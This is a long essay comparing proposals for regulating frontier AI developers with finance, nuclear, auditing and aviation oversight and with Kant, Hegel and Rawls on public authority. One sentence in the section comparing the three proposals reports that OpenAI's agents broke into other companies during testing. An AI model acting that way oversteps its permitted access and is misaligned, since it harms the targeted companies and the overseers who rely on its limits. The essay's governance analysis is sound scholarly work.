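American stockbrokers fund their own regulator, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes rules, examines firms and can expel people from the business. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*.

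The body Hassabis proposes would get most of its money from the industry, and its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. It would use its own benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier models. At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them before it could be deployed in the United States, wherever it came from. Hassabis also wants the body to develop secret tests that developers can't train their models to pass, and to be able to coordinate a slowdown if necessary.

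The idea of a FINRA-style regulator spread quickly. According to Lawfare, the site published a proposal in April, Google adopted the structure in June, and Bloomberg reported within days of Hassabis's essay that Treasury Secretary Bessent had helped develop a version for the White House. Fortune (2026) adds that the SEC would oversee the body because no other federal agency has explicit authority to delegate powers to a self-regulatory organisation.

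FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, and hardly any of them could hurt it by withholding fees or cooperation. An AI oversight body would get most of its money from perhaps half a dozen companies, and any of them could leave during the voluntary phase.

### Mandatory testing and the power to block

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) proposes legislation for developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

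Within six months of the law passing, each developer would also have to bring in an independent evaluator with no financial stake in the company. The evaluator would read the unredacted risk report, question the staff and publish a review. Anthropic warns of "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the least demanding evaluator, and suggests paying evaluators from a common fund and assigning the best ones to developers at random.

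The accompanying essay, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, is more definite than the framework about what should follow. Amodei compares frontier models to airliners and wants the government to block or reverse any release that fails high safety standards, as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground a plane. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes him as wanting that power from the first day. The framework offers lawmakers a range of options and says they could start with less strict ones. An agency might fine a developer, forbid it to deploy further models until it had fixed the problem, or restrict a model already in use. Lawmakers could also require the agency to go to court first, or bar it from acting on its own judgement when the evaluator hadn't found a risk.

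Even so, the developers do differ on this. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that the evaluator in OpenAI's June proposal can't block a release, and that most of the institutions such a regime needs don't exist yet.

| Test | Regulatory markets | Hassabis's standards body | Anthropic's mandatory testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it hold when costly? | Yes, if the government really does revoke lax regulators' licences | Not at first; later a model that failed would lose the American market | Yes, if lawmakers choose a version with the power to block |
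| Who can change or end it? | The legislature, though a developer can change its own regulator | The body and its federal overseer; at first any developer can leave | Congress, with an agency reviewing the thresholds every year |
| Who judges a breach? | A private regulator that the developer picked | The body, with its own tests | An evaluator, then the agency, with appeal to a court |
| In whose name? | The public's for the aims, the client's for much of the rest | The industry's and the government's together | The public's, through the agency |

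The stronger versions of Anthropic's proposal would bind developers most tightly. But all three proposals apply mainly when a developer releases a model, and models can also do harm during testing, as OpenAI's agents did in July when they broke into other companies. The risk reports in Anthropic's proposal would help somewhat, because they would also cover riskier models that a developer uses only internally. It is unclear under any of the proposals whether a body with good incentives also has the right to give orders, and critics suspect that any of them would entrench the leading companies.

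### Reactors after Three Mile Island

A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. Later that year, the companies that ran America's nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. Its teams, which include staff from other plants, visit each site about every two years and grade it from 1 to 5. The chief executives learn each other's grades at a private meeting, and the industry's mutual insurer charges poorly graded plants higher premiums.

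The plants got much better. Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. Federal regulators tightened their own rules over the same period, so INPO wasn't responsible for all of the improvement. Even so, this is probably the most encouraging case for peer inspection in any dangerous industry.

INPO still needed the government. It criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the owner to change. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then condemned the owner's recovery plan in a letter to its board, and the company's two top executives soon left. The chemical industry's voluntary safety programme, which had no such regulator behind it, did much worse.

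The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other*, because another bad accident anywhere might have closed every nuclear plant. Congress had also required every operator in the country to contribute if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, up to a limit that now exceeds $150 million per reactor. Operators therefore have a reason to worry about carelessness at other plants. They could also share what they knew without losing customers to one another, since most were local monopolies.

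Frontier developers have only part of the first advantage and almost none of the second. A disaster at one developer might lead to a crackdown on all of them, but each also hopes to profit if a rival gets into trouble. Congress could copy the financial tie by requiring every frontier developer to contribute money when one of them causes a catastrophe.

### Who pays the auditor

Companies have paid outsiders to check their accounts for more than a century. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, mostly consulting. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding huge debts. Andersen's partners had known about some of the accounting tricks and about how much Enron's business was worth to them. Madison had warned that officials who depend on another department for their pay are independent only in name.

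Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The act banned auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors. The SEC appoints the board's members. Listed companies and brokers fund the board through a compulsory fee, so no audit firm can threaten its income. The board inspects the largest firms every year and the rest at least every three years.

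Inspection seems to help. The accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign auditors whose governments let the board inspect them with others whose governments didn't. Those open to inspection warned more often that a client might fail, and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls. But in 2023 the board's inspectors found that 46% of the audits they examined rested on too little evidence. They pick many of the riskier audits, so the figure for all audits is presumably lower. And in 2019 KPMG, one of the four biggest firms, paid $50 million after some of its staff had obtained secret lists of the audits the board planned to inspect and revised the paperwork for them. Hassabis's secret tests would need better protection against such leaks.

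Congress let companies keep choosing and paying their own auditors, although a committee of the board now does this instead of the managers.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that the way auditors are chosen, paid and checked strongly affects how honestly they report. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues studied factories that had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of readings for airborne particles were over the legal limit, while independent re-tests put the figure at 59%. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors by lot, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and re-tested some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

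Anthropic's suggestions of a common fund and random assignment closely resemble this design. The White House accord has neither. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord calls for independent assessments without defining who may carry them out, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai has a conflict of interest herself, because she runs a company that sells such assessments, but she is right that the accord leaves these points undefined, and a developer could therefore satisfy it by hiring the firm that designed its safety controls.

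### Boeing and the aviation regulator

The FAA, Amodei's model for a regulator, has an excellent record overall. American airlines went almost sixteen years, from February 2009 to January 2025, without a major fatal crash. But the FAA also shows that a regulator with full power to block a product can still approve a deadly one.

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorises employees of the manufacturer to do much of the work. By the time of the Boeing 737 MAX, roughly 1,500 Boeing employees worked under this arrangement, and about 45 FAA staff oversaw them. The FAA had handed about a third of the certification plans to Boeing early in the project, and nearly nine tenths by late 2016.

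The MAX had new software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Boeing made the software much more powerful late in the design, and key FAA engineers never learned of the change. Boeing also had a reason to play down the software, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents who did certification work at Boeing said they had felt undue pressure. Two MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

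Hadfield and Clark blame inadequate funding, since government inspectors had repeatedly warned that the FAA's oversight was too weak. Funding was surely part of the problem. Any agency that oversees frontier AI will find it even harder to hire people who understand the product as well as its makers do.

The crashes also raise a problem for the deterrence calculation. They cost Boeing over $20 billion, many times what it could have saved on simulator training, yet the prospect of such a loss didn't deter it. A company's decisions are made by individuals, whose gains and losses can differ from the company's. The managers who kept the MAX on schedule got the credit at once, while the losses came years later and fell mostly on shareholders. Boeing's chief executive lost his job but left with about $62 million.

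Madison said that an official's personal interest must be tied to the office. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act does this by making chief executives certify their company's accounts and threatening them with up to twenty years in prison if they wilfully certify false ones. Anthropic's framework would have each developer name an officer accountable for its safety policy, but the fines it describes scale with the company's revenue.

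### Cows on a Swiss mountain

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied people who restrained themselves without much help from a state. Her book *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes Törbel, a Swiss village whose families have shared summer pastures for over five hundred years. A rule from 1517 forbids any family to send more cows up the mountain than it can feed through the winter. The official who fines offenders keeps half of each fine, which gives him a reason to count the cows carefully.

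Ostrom compared cases like this with commons that people had ruined, and drew out eight conditions that the lasting ones mostly shared.

| Ostrom's condition | Among frontier developers |
|---|---|
| It is clear who may use the resource | Partly: the leading American firms are easy to list, but rivals can enter from anywhere |
| The rules fit local circumstances, and costs match benefits | Doubtful: a pause costs the leader and the stragglers quite different amounts |
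| Most people whom the rules affect can help change them | Developers can; the public can't |
| Monitors are users themselves, or answer to them | Starting, with evaluators at Anthropic |
| Penalties start small and grow with repeated offences | No: the developers have agreed on no penalties |
| Users have a cheap, quick way to settle disputes | No |
| The government lets users make their own rules | Doubtful, because of antitrust law |
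| Large systems consist of smaller ones, in layers | Hardly: state laws and the federal accord don't fit together |

Several of these gaps could be fixed. Congress could pass a limited antitrust exemption, and the developers could set up a disputes panel and a scale of fines within months. The third condition is harder to meet. Törbel's families bore most of the harm from overgrazing, so a rule that suited them was roughly the right rule, but much of the harm from a reckless AI developer would fall on people with no vote in the developers' association.

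The first condition may be even harder to meet. A village can keep a stranger's cows off its pasture, but if Meta stayed out of the developers' association, it could go on training models as before unless the members persuaded Nvidia to stop selling it chips. Nvidia would lose one of its largest customers by agreeing. In *The Dignity-Centric Stack*, Garrido Merchán (2026) favors a commons to govern AI's whole supply chain, but grants that such a commons could bind only those who join and that a dominant supplier could sway it by threatening to leave.

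## The view that only public authority can bind private interests

Philosophers who hold this view think that private arrangements, from a contract to Garrido Merchán's commons, can bind only those who join them. In their view, only an authority that acts in everyone's name has standing to make rules for everyone, so even companies with entirely good intentions lack it, whether they act alone or as a group. Kant gave the most rigorous argument for this, and Hegel described most fully what happens to private interests under such an authority.

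### One person's will is no law for another

Kant thought that people are born with only one right, the right to freedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Social and Political Philosophy* quotes his definition of freedom as "independence from being constrained by another's choice". Each person has this freedom to the extent that everyone else can have it too. It means that nobody becomes another person's master just by deciding to, and it doesn't depend on being happy or having plenty of options.

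Property seems to be an exception to this rule. Suppose a woman fences a field that no one owns. Everyone else then has a new duty to keep off it, even when she is away. In *Science of Right* (1797), which recent translators call the *Doctrine of Right*, Kant objects that a single person's will "cannot serve as a compulsory law for all".

Ripstein (2009), in *Three Defects in the State of Nature*, explains the objection by separating people's circumstances from their duties. If someone buys the rare stamp that a collector was saving up for, the collector is disappointed, but his duties haven't changed, because he already had to leave the stamp alone when it belonged to the previous owner. Fencing an unowned field gives other people a duty they didn't have before. A patent does too, so an inventor has to get one from a public office. A neighbour can't issue it, because the neighbour has no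 more right than the inventor to forbid everyone else to copy the invention.

Ripstein thinks nobody may force you into an arrangement merely because you would benefit, so it isn't enough that property makes nearly everyone better off in the long run. This raises a difficulty for Hume's conventions and Gauthier's fair bargains, since an outsider can admire the bargain and still ask why it binds him. Even if our ancestors had agreed to divide up the earth, they would have needed authority over their descendants to bind them. Nor is the outsider bound because he would have agreed if asked, since nobody asked him.

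Kant concludes that the woman's claim can bind others only if a "common, collective, and authoritative will" stands behind it. She still acts alone when she puts up the fence, but she uses a power that everyone, including the neighbours she shuts out, has given equally to all through a legislature.

### Guard dogs and boundary disputes

Kant thinks that even if everybody agreed about who owned what, they would have no enforceable duty to respect one another's property without a guarantee that others would do the same. Ripstein imagines one neighbour with weapons and trained guard dogs and another with neither. If the unarmed neighbour respects the other's property while the armed one takes whatever he likes, the unarmed neighbour is serving the armed one's purposes. An armed neighbour who was kind might take nothing, but the unarmed one's safety would still depend on that kindness lasting.

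Hobbes similarly worried that whoever keeps an agreement first will be cheated. Kant's point is about what people may demand of each other, and it would hold even if nobody cheated. He thinks the remedy is a public power that guarantees everyone's rights at once. If someone takes your pen, it is still yours, and an official who makes the thief return it gives you back only what was already yours. Having to return stolen things also discourages theft, but Ripstein treats that as secondary.

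People can also disagree about what a rule requires. A rule can't settle how it should be applied, because instructions for applying it would need further instructions, and so on without end. Two farmers may each sincerely believe that the boundary runs on the other's side of a ditch. Without a court, neither has to accept the other's opinion. If one gives way, it will be out of fear or because the strip of land isn't worth a fight. A court can end the dispute because its judges have everyone's authority to decide, even though they may be wrong about the ditch.

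| What private parties lack | What happens without it | Kant's remedy | Which of the four tests it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A will that can create duties for everyone | A rule binds only those who accept it | A legislature | In whose name? Who can change or end it? |
| A guarantee that others will keep the same rule | Nobody owes restraint to anyone else | An executive that acts under the law | Does it hold when costly? |
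| A judge who isn't a party | Each side decides its own case | Courts | Who judges a breach? |

Kant says that all this is true "no matter how good and right-loving human beings might be". He therefore divides power for a different reason from Madison, who wanted ambitious officials to hold one another back. Kant worries that even a perfectly good judge would only be imposing his own will if he could rewrite the law to suit the case in front of him.

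Kant concludes that people who can't avoid dealing with one another may compel each other to live under a common public law. In *The Postulate of Public Right*, Capps and Rivers (2024) regard this idea of the state as the culmination of Kant's whole practical philosophy.

The weak point is the step from "everyone's will" to an actual government, which consists of ordinary people with wills of their own. Kant requires only that a lawmaker pass laws that the whole people could have agreed to, and a king might do that without asking them. Kant also denied the vote to all women, and to servants and others who depended on someone else for a living. A servant might reasonably ask in what sense a law made without her vote expressed her will. The argument gives a strong reason to have some public authority, but it helps much less in deciding whether a particular government qualifies.

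### Clubs that police themselves

People who prefer voluntary institutions can point to cases where private order worked well. In 1734 Parliament banned many speculative share deals, so no court would enforce them. London's brokers kept making them in coffee houses, but refused to deal with anyone who defaulted, and later wrote defaulters' names on a blackboard. Their club became the London Stock Exchange. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *How private governance mitigates AI risk* (2023) extends this preference to AI.

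Robert Nozick took the idea furthest in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He argued that people without a government would hire firms to protect them, and that one firm would come to dominate each territory. That firm would stop people who hadn't hired it from enforcing their own rights by unreliable methods, and would compensate them by protecting them too. Nozick thought it would then be a minimal state, and would have become one without violating anybody's rights.

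The brokers' methods worked only on people who wanted to keep trading with them. Kant accepts that voluntary societies can exist without a state and may run smoothly. But as Ripstein points out, members can leave when their aims change, even if they all sincerely believe that they are bound. Nozick's dominant firm can make outsiders obey, but if it had no right to judge them when it was one small firm among twenty, it is hard to see how it acquired that right by growing. It also decides for itself how much compensation it owes.

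Defenders of voluntary institutions are right that Swiss villagers knew far more about their pasture than any official in the capital. But one of Ostrom's conditions for a lasting commons was that the government let the users make their own rules, so the villages she studied aren't really an alternative to public authority.

### Why Hegel thought the state was no contract

Hegel's *Philosophy of Right* (1821) discusses contracts well before it discusses the state. Paragraph 75 describes a contract as made by two people who could each have chosen otherwise. Their separate wills happen to coincide about a particular thing that its owner is free to give up, and Hegel calls this a common will. When a farmer sells a horse, for example, he and the buyer want the same thing only for the duration of the sale.

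Hegel denies that a state could arise from a contract, whether of all with all or between the people and a king. People are born into a state and can't leave it whenever they like. In paragraph 258 he adds that if the state existed only to protect property and personal freedom, belonging to it would be optional. In a note to paragraph 182, he says that people who picture the state as a partnership are really describing civil society, his name for the world of work and trade between the family and the state.

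The appeal to birth is unconvincing by itself, since a serf was also born into serfdom. Kant at least offers a reason why people should accept public authority, wherever they were born. Hegel adds a clear account of what a contract can't do. If the parties who made a rule can cancel it together, they have only a common will, which lasts as long as their wishes coincide. The four developers' contract to test new models was of this kind, even though a court could enforce it in the meantime.

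### A market with the state outside it

Hegel writes in paragraph 182 that each person in civil society is his own end and treats everyone else as a means. Yet even a selfish baker needs customers to prosper, so he has to bake what they like and keep hours that suit them. Everyone depends on everyone else in this way, and in paragraph 183 Hegel calls the result a system of complete interdependence. He had read Adam Smith and admired political economy for finding laws in such a mass of chance events.

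People inside this system see only what Hegel calls the "external state", the courts, officials and taxes that they put up with because they need them. Hegel notes in paragraph 184 that most people regard taxes as an injury to their own interests, although they couldn't pursue those interests if nobody paid taxes. In paragraph 186, he insists that the baker serves a general good from necessity and not from freedom. The mutual advantage view can rely only on this kind of necessity.

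Hegel did not want to abolish private interest. In paragraph 185 he criticises Plato for excluding private property and the choice of an occupation from his ideal republic. But he also thought that private wants have no natural limit. People can always be more comfortable, and he remarks that the idea of a new comfort often comes from somebody who hopes to profit by supplying it. Needing to trade makes people considerate towards their customers but does little to limit their own wants.

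### Inspectors and guilds

In paragraphs 230 to 249, Hegel sets a public authority over the market. He calls it *Polizei*, which in his day covered street lighting, bridges, public health and the price of bread as well as crime. His main reason, given in paragraph 232, is that even lawful private actions have effects that the people who perform them cannot control and that may injure others.

In paragraph 236, Hegel applies this to business. Producers and consumers have different interests, and although the market often balances them, Hegel thinks they also need a control that "stands above both". A baker offers bread to the public at large, so the public has a right not to be cheated. Big industries need the most supervision because they depend on distant events that the people who live by them can't grasp as a whole. Hegel places the building of the pyramids, where the state decided what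 everyone worked on, at the opposite extreme from free trade.

He admits that such regulation has limits. In paragraph 234, he writes that no fixed line separates harmless actions from harmful ones, and that officials tend to become pedantic and try to control everything. He also did not expect them to cure poverty. He argues in paragraph 245 that if the rich support the poor directly, the poor lose their self-respect, and if the poor are given work instead, they produce goods that nobody can afford to buy.

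Hegel relied on corporations to change what people want, which inspection may not do. A baker whom an inspector stops from putting chalk in the flour may still want to. By a corporation Hegel meant something like a guild, an association of people in the same trade, not a shareholder company. In paragraphs 250 to 256 he explains how it educates its members. It admits them for their skill and honesty, so membership shows that a person is good at the work. It also helps them through bad times. A tradesman who belongs to no such body can win respect only by displaying his success, and "to these proofs no limits can be set". A member already has that respect and a secure living, so he is free to care about the good of the trade. He also helps run something larger than his own business, which Hegel thought modern states seldom allow ordinary citizens to do.

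This works only under state supervision. In Hegel's scheme, an association becomes a corporation when the state authorises it, and he warns in paragraph 255 that without state oversight corporations would "ossify" and decline into castes.

### Whether an AI industry body could educate its members

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is perhaps the nearest modern equivalent to a Hegelian corporation. Its members cared what their peers thought of them, their livelihoods were secure, and a federal regulator oversaw them all. INPO is some evidence that Hegel was right about how associations can change their members and about the conditions under which they do so.

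Frontier developers meet those conditions much less well. The standards body that Hassabis proposes would have a federal overseer, as Hegel required, and its experts could spread good practice. But it couldn't guarantee that a company that slowed down would keep its customers, and antitrust law would probably stop it from trying. Without that guarantee, a developer would still have to prove itself with its latest model. Companies are also odd guild members, because only the people who run them can feel shame before their peers, and those people can be gone within a year.

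An association of AI engineers would suit Hegel's purpose better, because engineers, like his tradesmen, spend their working lives in one craft.

| Hegel's condition | Association of developers | Association of engineers |
|---|---|---|
| The state authorises and supervises it | Yes, under Hassabis's plan | Only if a legislature set up a licensing system |
| It admits members for skill and honesty | Hardly; a powerful enough model would do | Possible, as in medicine |
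| It supports members in bad times | No | Possible, with a fund for people who lose their jobs by refusing unsafe work |
| It gives members a standing that doesn't depend on profit | Only a little | More, though many engineers own shares in their employers |

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* already share a concern that goes beyond their own firms. But no body can admit or expel them, and AI developers still lack the profession that Mittelstadt found missing in 2019.

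Neither association could make rules for outsiders on its own authority. Erman and Furendal, in *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, give a democratic reason for this. They think the people affected by AI should decide together, as equals, what its governance should aim to achieve. Technology companies influence those decisions through expertise and market power, but nobody has authorised them to decide on anyone else's behalf. When governments invite them to help make the rules, they represent only themselves. Even a company that faithfully passed on the public's worries would lack that authorisation, because it would have appointed itself to speak for the public.

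Authority can come from an election, as it does for members of the European Parliament, or from a body that voters have elected. Erman and Furendal mention the International Committee of the Red Cross, which has a mandate under the Geneva Conventions to monitor how states apply humanitarian law. Such mandates typically go to organisations with a moral mission rather than to companies. Companies can still make governance more open and accountable, for example by publishing what they know, but this doesn't make them representatives of the public. Erman and Furendal would judge a set of rules partly by who set its aims, so they would still object to an industry code even if it prevented a great deal of harm.

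### The fear that the state will absorb the individual

In paragraph 260, Hegel admires the modern state for letting private interest develop fully while still bringing it back to a common end. He thought ancient republics couldn't do this, and that private ambition helped to destroy them. A modern citizen who pursues a career and wealth comes to rely on laws and associations, which he eventually values for their own sake. On this account, the state can subordinate private interests without suppressing them.

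Liberals have often suspected that suppression would follow anyway. Karl Popper's *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) treated Hegel as a forerunner of totalitarianism. Hegel's preface to the *Philosophy of Right* gives this reading some support. In it, he identifies what is right with "the commands of the state" and the claims of society, and holds that philosophy should serve the state. Hegel also opposed universal suffrage because he thought most people lacked the political education for it.

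Hegel did not simply serve the Prussian government, though. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hegel* describes him as wanting a strong central authority together with a good deal of local self-government. In 1831 a newspaper began printing his essay criticising England's plans for electoral reform, and the Prussian king stopped it from printing the rest. Hegel also held that people have duties to the state only in proportion to their rights against it, so a state that demanded everything of its citizens and gave them no rights would fail by his own standard. But he doesn't provide a reliable way for citizens to say that it has failed.

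Kant is a safer guide than Hegel on this point, because he thought the state existed to secure freedom and that a government which treated its citizens as children, even for their own good, was the most despotic kind. But he also denied that people may rebel against such a government. Someone who accepts Kant's or Hegel's case for public authority therefore still has to add elections, a free press and courts that can rule against the government.

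### Officials with interests of their own

In *Critique of Hegel's Philosophy of Right* (1843), Marx examines Hegel's claim in paragraph 261 that the state is both an external power to which private interests must give way and the purpose that those interests had all along. Marx calls this an "unresolved antinomy". If private interests already have the state as their purpose, it is unclear why the state should have to overrule them, or in what sense they share its purpose if it does.

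Marx's best-known objection concerns civil servants, whom Hegel had called the universal class because their work aims at the general good. Marx answered that the individual official turns the state's purpose into the private one of getting promoted, and that officials as a group guard their secrets and treat the state as their own property. Hegel had expected good salaries to keep officials honest, along with supervision by their superiors from above and the corporations from below. Marx thought this offered little protection, since the superiors had made the same career.

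What Marx described will seem plausible to anyone who has read about the FAA and Boeing, and it closely resembles regulatory capture. It is a good reason not to trust an office merely because it is public. But it doesn't favour private government, because a developer's directors have careers too. An official who bends a rule to please a future employer violates a duty that a court or a newspaper can hold him to, while a director who puts profit ahead of strangers' safety may be doing what the job requires. The states that later governed in Marx's name also gave officials far more power than Hegel's Prussia had, and abolished most of the independent associations that might have watched them.

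### What remains without the metaphysics

Hegel believed that the state was the work of the Idea, his term for a kind of reason that realises itself in history. In paragraph 262, he says that the Idea divides itself into the family and civil society in order to return to itself as something higher. Marx called this "logical, pantheistic mysticism" and said that Hegel had reversed the relationship. In Marx's view, the state is made by people living in families and working for a living, not by the Idea.

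Most readers today would side with Marx about that, but much of Hegel's argument is unaffected. The distinction between a common will that its parties can dissolve and a law that they can't still describes how contracts and laws work. Private actions injure outsiders, whatever one thinks about reason in history, so there is still a case for a control that stands above producers and consumers. The account of corporations becomes a hypothesis about how people behave in groups, which examples like INPO can support or undermine.

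Hegel's confidence in the state is harder to defend. Without the Idea, nothing guarantees that a modern state will bring private interests back to a common end or that its officials will aim at the general good, though some states may do both. His conclusion therefore has to be weakened from a claim about what the state is to a claim about what a state would have to be like to bind private interests.

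Kant's argument needs less metaphysics, but it still rests on assumptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that scholars still disagree about whether his theory of law depends on his moral theory. Either way, the argument requires accepting that being subject to another person's choice is wrong in itself, even when that person chooses well. Someone who cares only about results could reasonably prefer a wise company to a foolish parliament.

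### Peace while the balance lasts

John Rawls wanted an account of political order that people could accept without first agreeing about metaphysics or religion. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) he contrasts two ways an order can be stable. The first, a modus vivendi, is like a treaty between hostile states. Each state keeps the treaty because breaking it would not serve its interests, and each would pursue its own aims at the other's expense if circumstances changed. Rawls's example is toleration between Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century. Both believed that a ruler should uphold the true religion and suppress heresy, so whichever side became strong enough would have stopped tolerating the other.

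An order is stable for the right reasons when people keep to it because they think it fair, each from within their own beliefs, and would still do so if their side became dominant. How long a peace has lasted is therefore weak evidence of whether it is stable in this way or only a modus vivendi. That depends on what would happen if the balance of power shifted. The pact between two developers that expect to race repeatedly is clearly a modus vivendi, because it collapses once the prize for racing alone is large enough.

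This fills a gap in Kant's account of law, which concerns only what people do, not why. A law binds even someone who obeys it only from fear of the police. But if everybody, including the police, obeyed for that reason, the law wouldn't last long.

Some philosophers think Rawls asked for too much. John Gray argued in *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000) that people disagree so deeply about how to live that a decent modus vivendi is the best they can hope for. Rawls himself allowed that a modus vivendi may grow into something better, as people who accept a constitution as a truce get used to it, learn to trust their opponents and come to value it for its own sake.

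Rawls assumed that citizens have a sense of justice. A company doesn't have one, although the people in it may. It would be unwise to wait for developers to support a public rule for the right reasons. The rule could still be stable if enough voters, officials and engineers supported it for those reasons, because they would keep it in force when a developer became rich enough to want it gone.

### Government first, self-regulation second

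Ferretti (2022), in *An institutionalist approach to AI ethics*, applies these ideas to AI companies. He starts from what Rawls and Samuel Scheffler called a division of moral labour. Public institutions look after justice in society as a whole, while people and businesses mostly obey the rules, pay their taxes and otherwise pursue their own aims. This way, everyone doesn't have to keep working out what justice requires. Ferretti thinks governments should take the lead on AI for three reasons, which Justice Everywhere's *Public-private collaboration in the governance of AI* illustrates.

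One reason for this view is legitimacy. When Facebook uses software to decide whether a post is hate speech or fair comment, it settles a question that citizens disagree about, and a democratic procedure has a better claim to settle it than a company does. A second reason is stable compliance. A government can compel every firm to protect people's privacy, including firms that would rather not, so careful firms don't have to rely on the goodwill of the rest. A third reason is efficiency. Automation may put some people out of work and make others rich, and a government can gather information and coordinate a response across the whole economy, while a single firm sees only its own part.

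The argument from efficiency is the weakest of the three for frontier AI. Hadfield and Clark proposed private regulators because governments know too little about the technology, and a government that can't understand a risk report won't coordinate much. Ferretti says governments are the best instruments in principle, "if not yet in practice". Legitimacy doesn't depend on expertise in the same way. An elected legislature can get expertise by hiring advisers, but a company has no comparable way to get a mandate from voters.

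Other philosophers reject the division of labour. Liam Murphy argued that if justice matters, people should pursue it directly and not only through institutions. Onora O'Neill pointed out that where states are weak or unjust, companies may be the only bodies able to advance justice. Ferretti keeps the division but accepts that firms owe more when governments fail.

According to Justice Everywhere, AI developers should first help repair the government's failure by trying to make public institutions more legitimate where legitimacy is lacking, supporting the quick adoption of binding laws, and giving lawmakers the information they need to write them. Self-regulation is permissible only when this isn't possible. *AI Ethics' Institutional Turn* similarly calls for binding law, together with changes in how AI organisations make decisions, because a very large number of voluntary codes seem to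 have done little to improve what those organisations do.

Firms that help write the law may write it in their own favour. Erman and Furendal warn of regulatory capture, and mention that OpenAI lobbied European lawmakers during negotiations over the AI Act. Ferretti's advice is safest to follow if companies supply facts, in public where possible, and leave the decisions to people voters can remove. A legislature could also ask rival firms and independent evaluators to check those facts.

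Outsiders can use Ferretti's order of priorities to judge a company before any adequate law exists. A developer that voluntarily admits evaluators while lobbying against a law requiring outside audits has reversed that order. If Alex Bores is right about OpenAI's lobbying, OpenAI's best defence would be to propose a better bill to lawmakers.

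## Whether developers' promises hold when they become costly

Until lawmakers write better rules, the main restraint on frontier developers is their own promises. Hardly anyone doubts that developers keep promises that are easy to keep, but people disagree about what they do when keeping a promise would let a rival take their customers or the lead.

Defenders of mutual advantage expect a developer to keep its promises as long as its rivals keep theirs, because it would lose more in a general race than it could gain by cheating. Defenders of trust expect a developer to keep a safety promise even when a rival doesn't, if its directors really hold their power for the public. Critics of both views expect developers to rewrite promises that are about to become burdensome. A company seldom needs to break a promise that it wrote and can amend, so these critics check how its promises have changed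 as well as whether it has broken them.

### The White House pledges of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangers, share information about risks, and protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The commitments were to last until regulations covered the same issues.

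*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the commitments, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every answer separately, agreed on 76% of the scores, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

Companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Meta scored 67%, Nvidia 50% and Apple 13%. Scores varied more between promises than between companies.

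| What the companies promised | Companies with public evidence of doing it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing safety information | 16 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share information with governments | 2 |
| Test for every kind of risk on the White House's list | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

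Reporting what a model can do is also good advertising, and the companies earned the point for a forum by joining a government-run consortium. Most of the promises near the bottom of the table bring in no customers. But cost can't explain all the scores, since a company could teach citizens about AI quite cheaply and none earned the point for doing so.

Security for model weights had the lowest average of the eight commitments, at 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. (Another passage of the paper gives 22.9%, but the individual scores fit the lower figure.)

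These scores may be too low, because companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments. A company with an excellent programme for catching spies among its staff, for example, has good reason not to disclose it. Other scores are probably too high. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some of the abuse. Because several companies didn't make AI-generated sound or images, they got full marks for labelling them.

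The study also can't show what the companies would have done without the commitments. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the pledges mostly recorded existing differences.

### Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more demanding promise, and four others joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, stating what level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the model's risks below that level.

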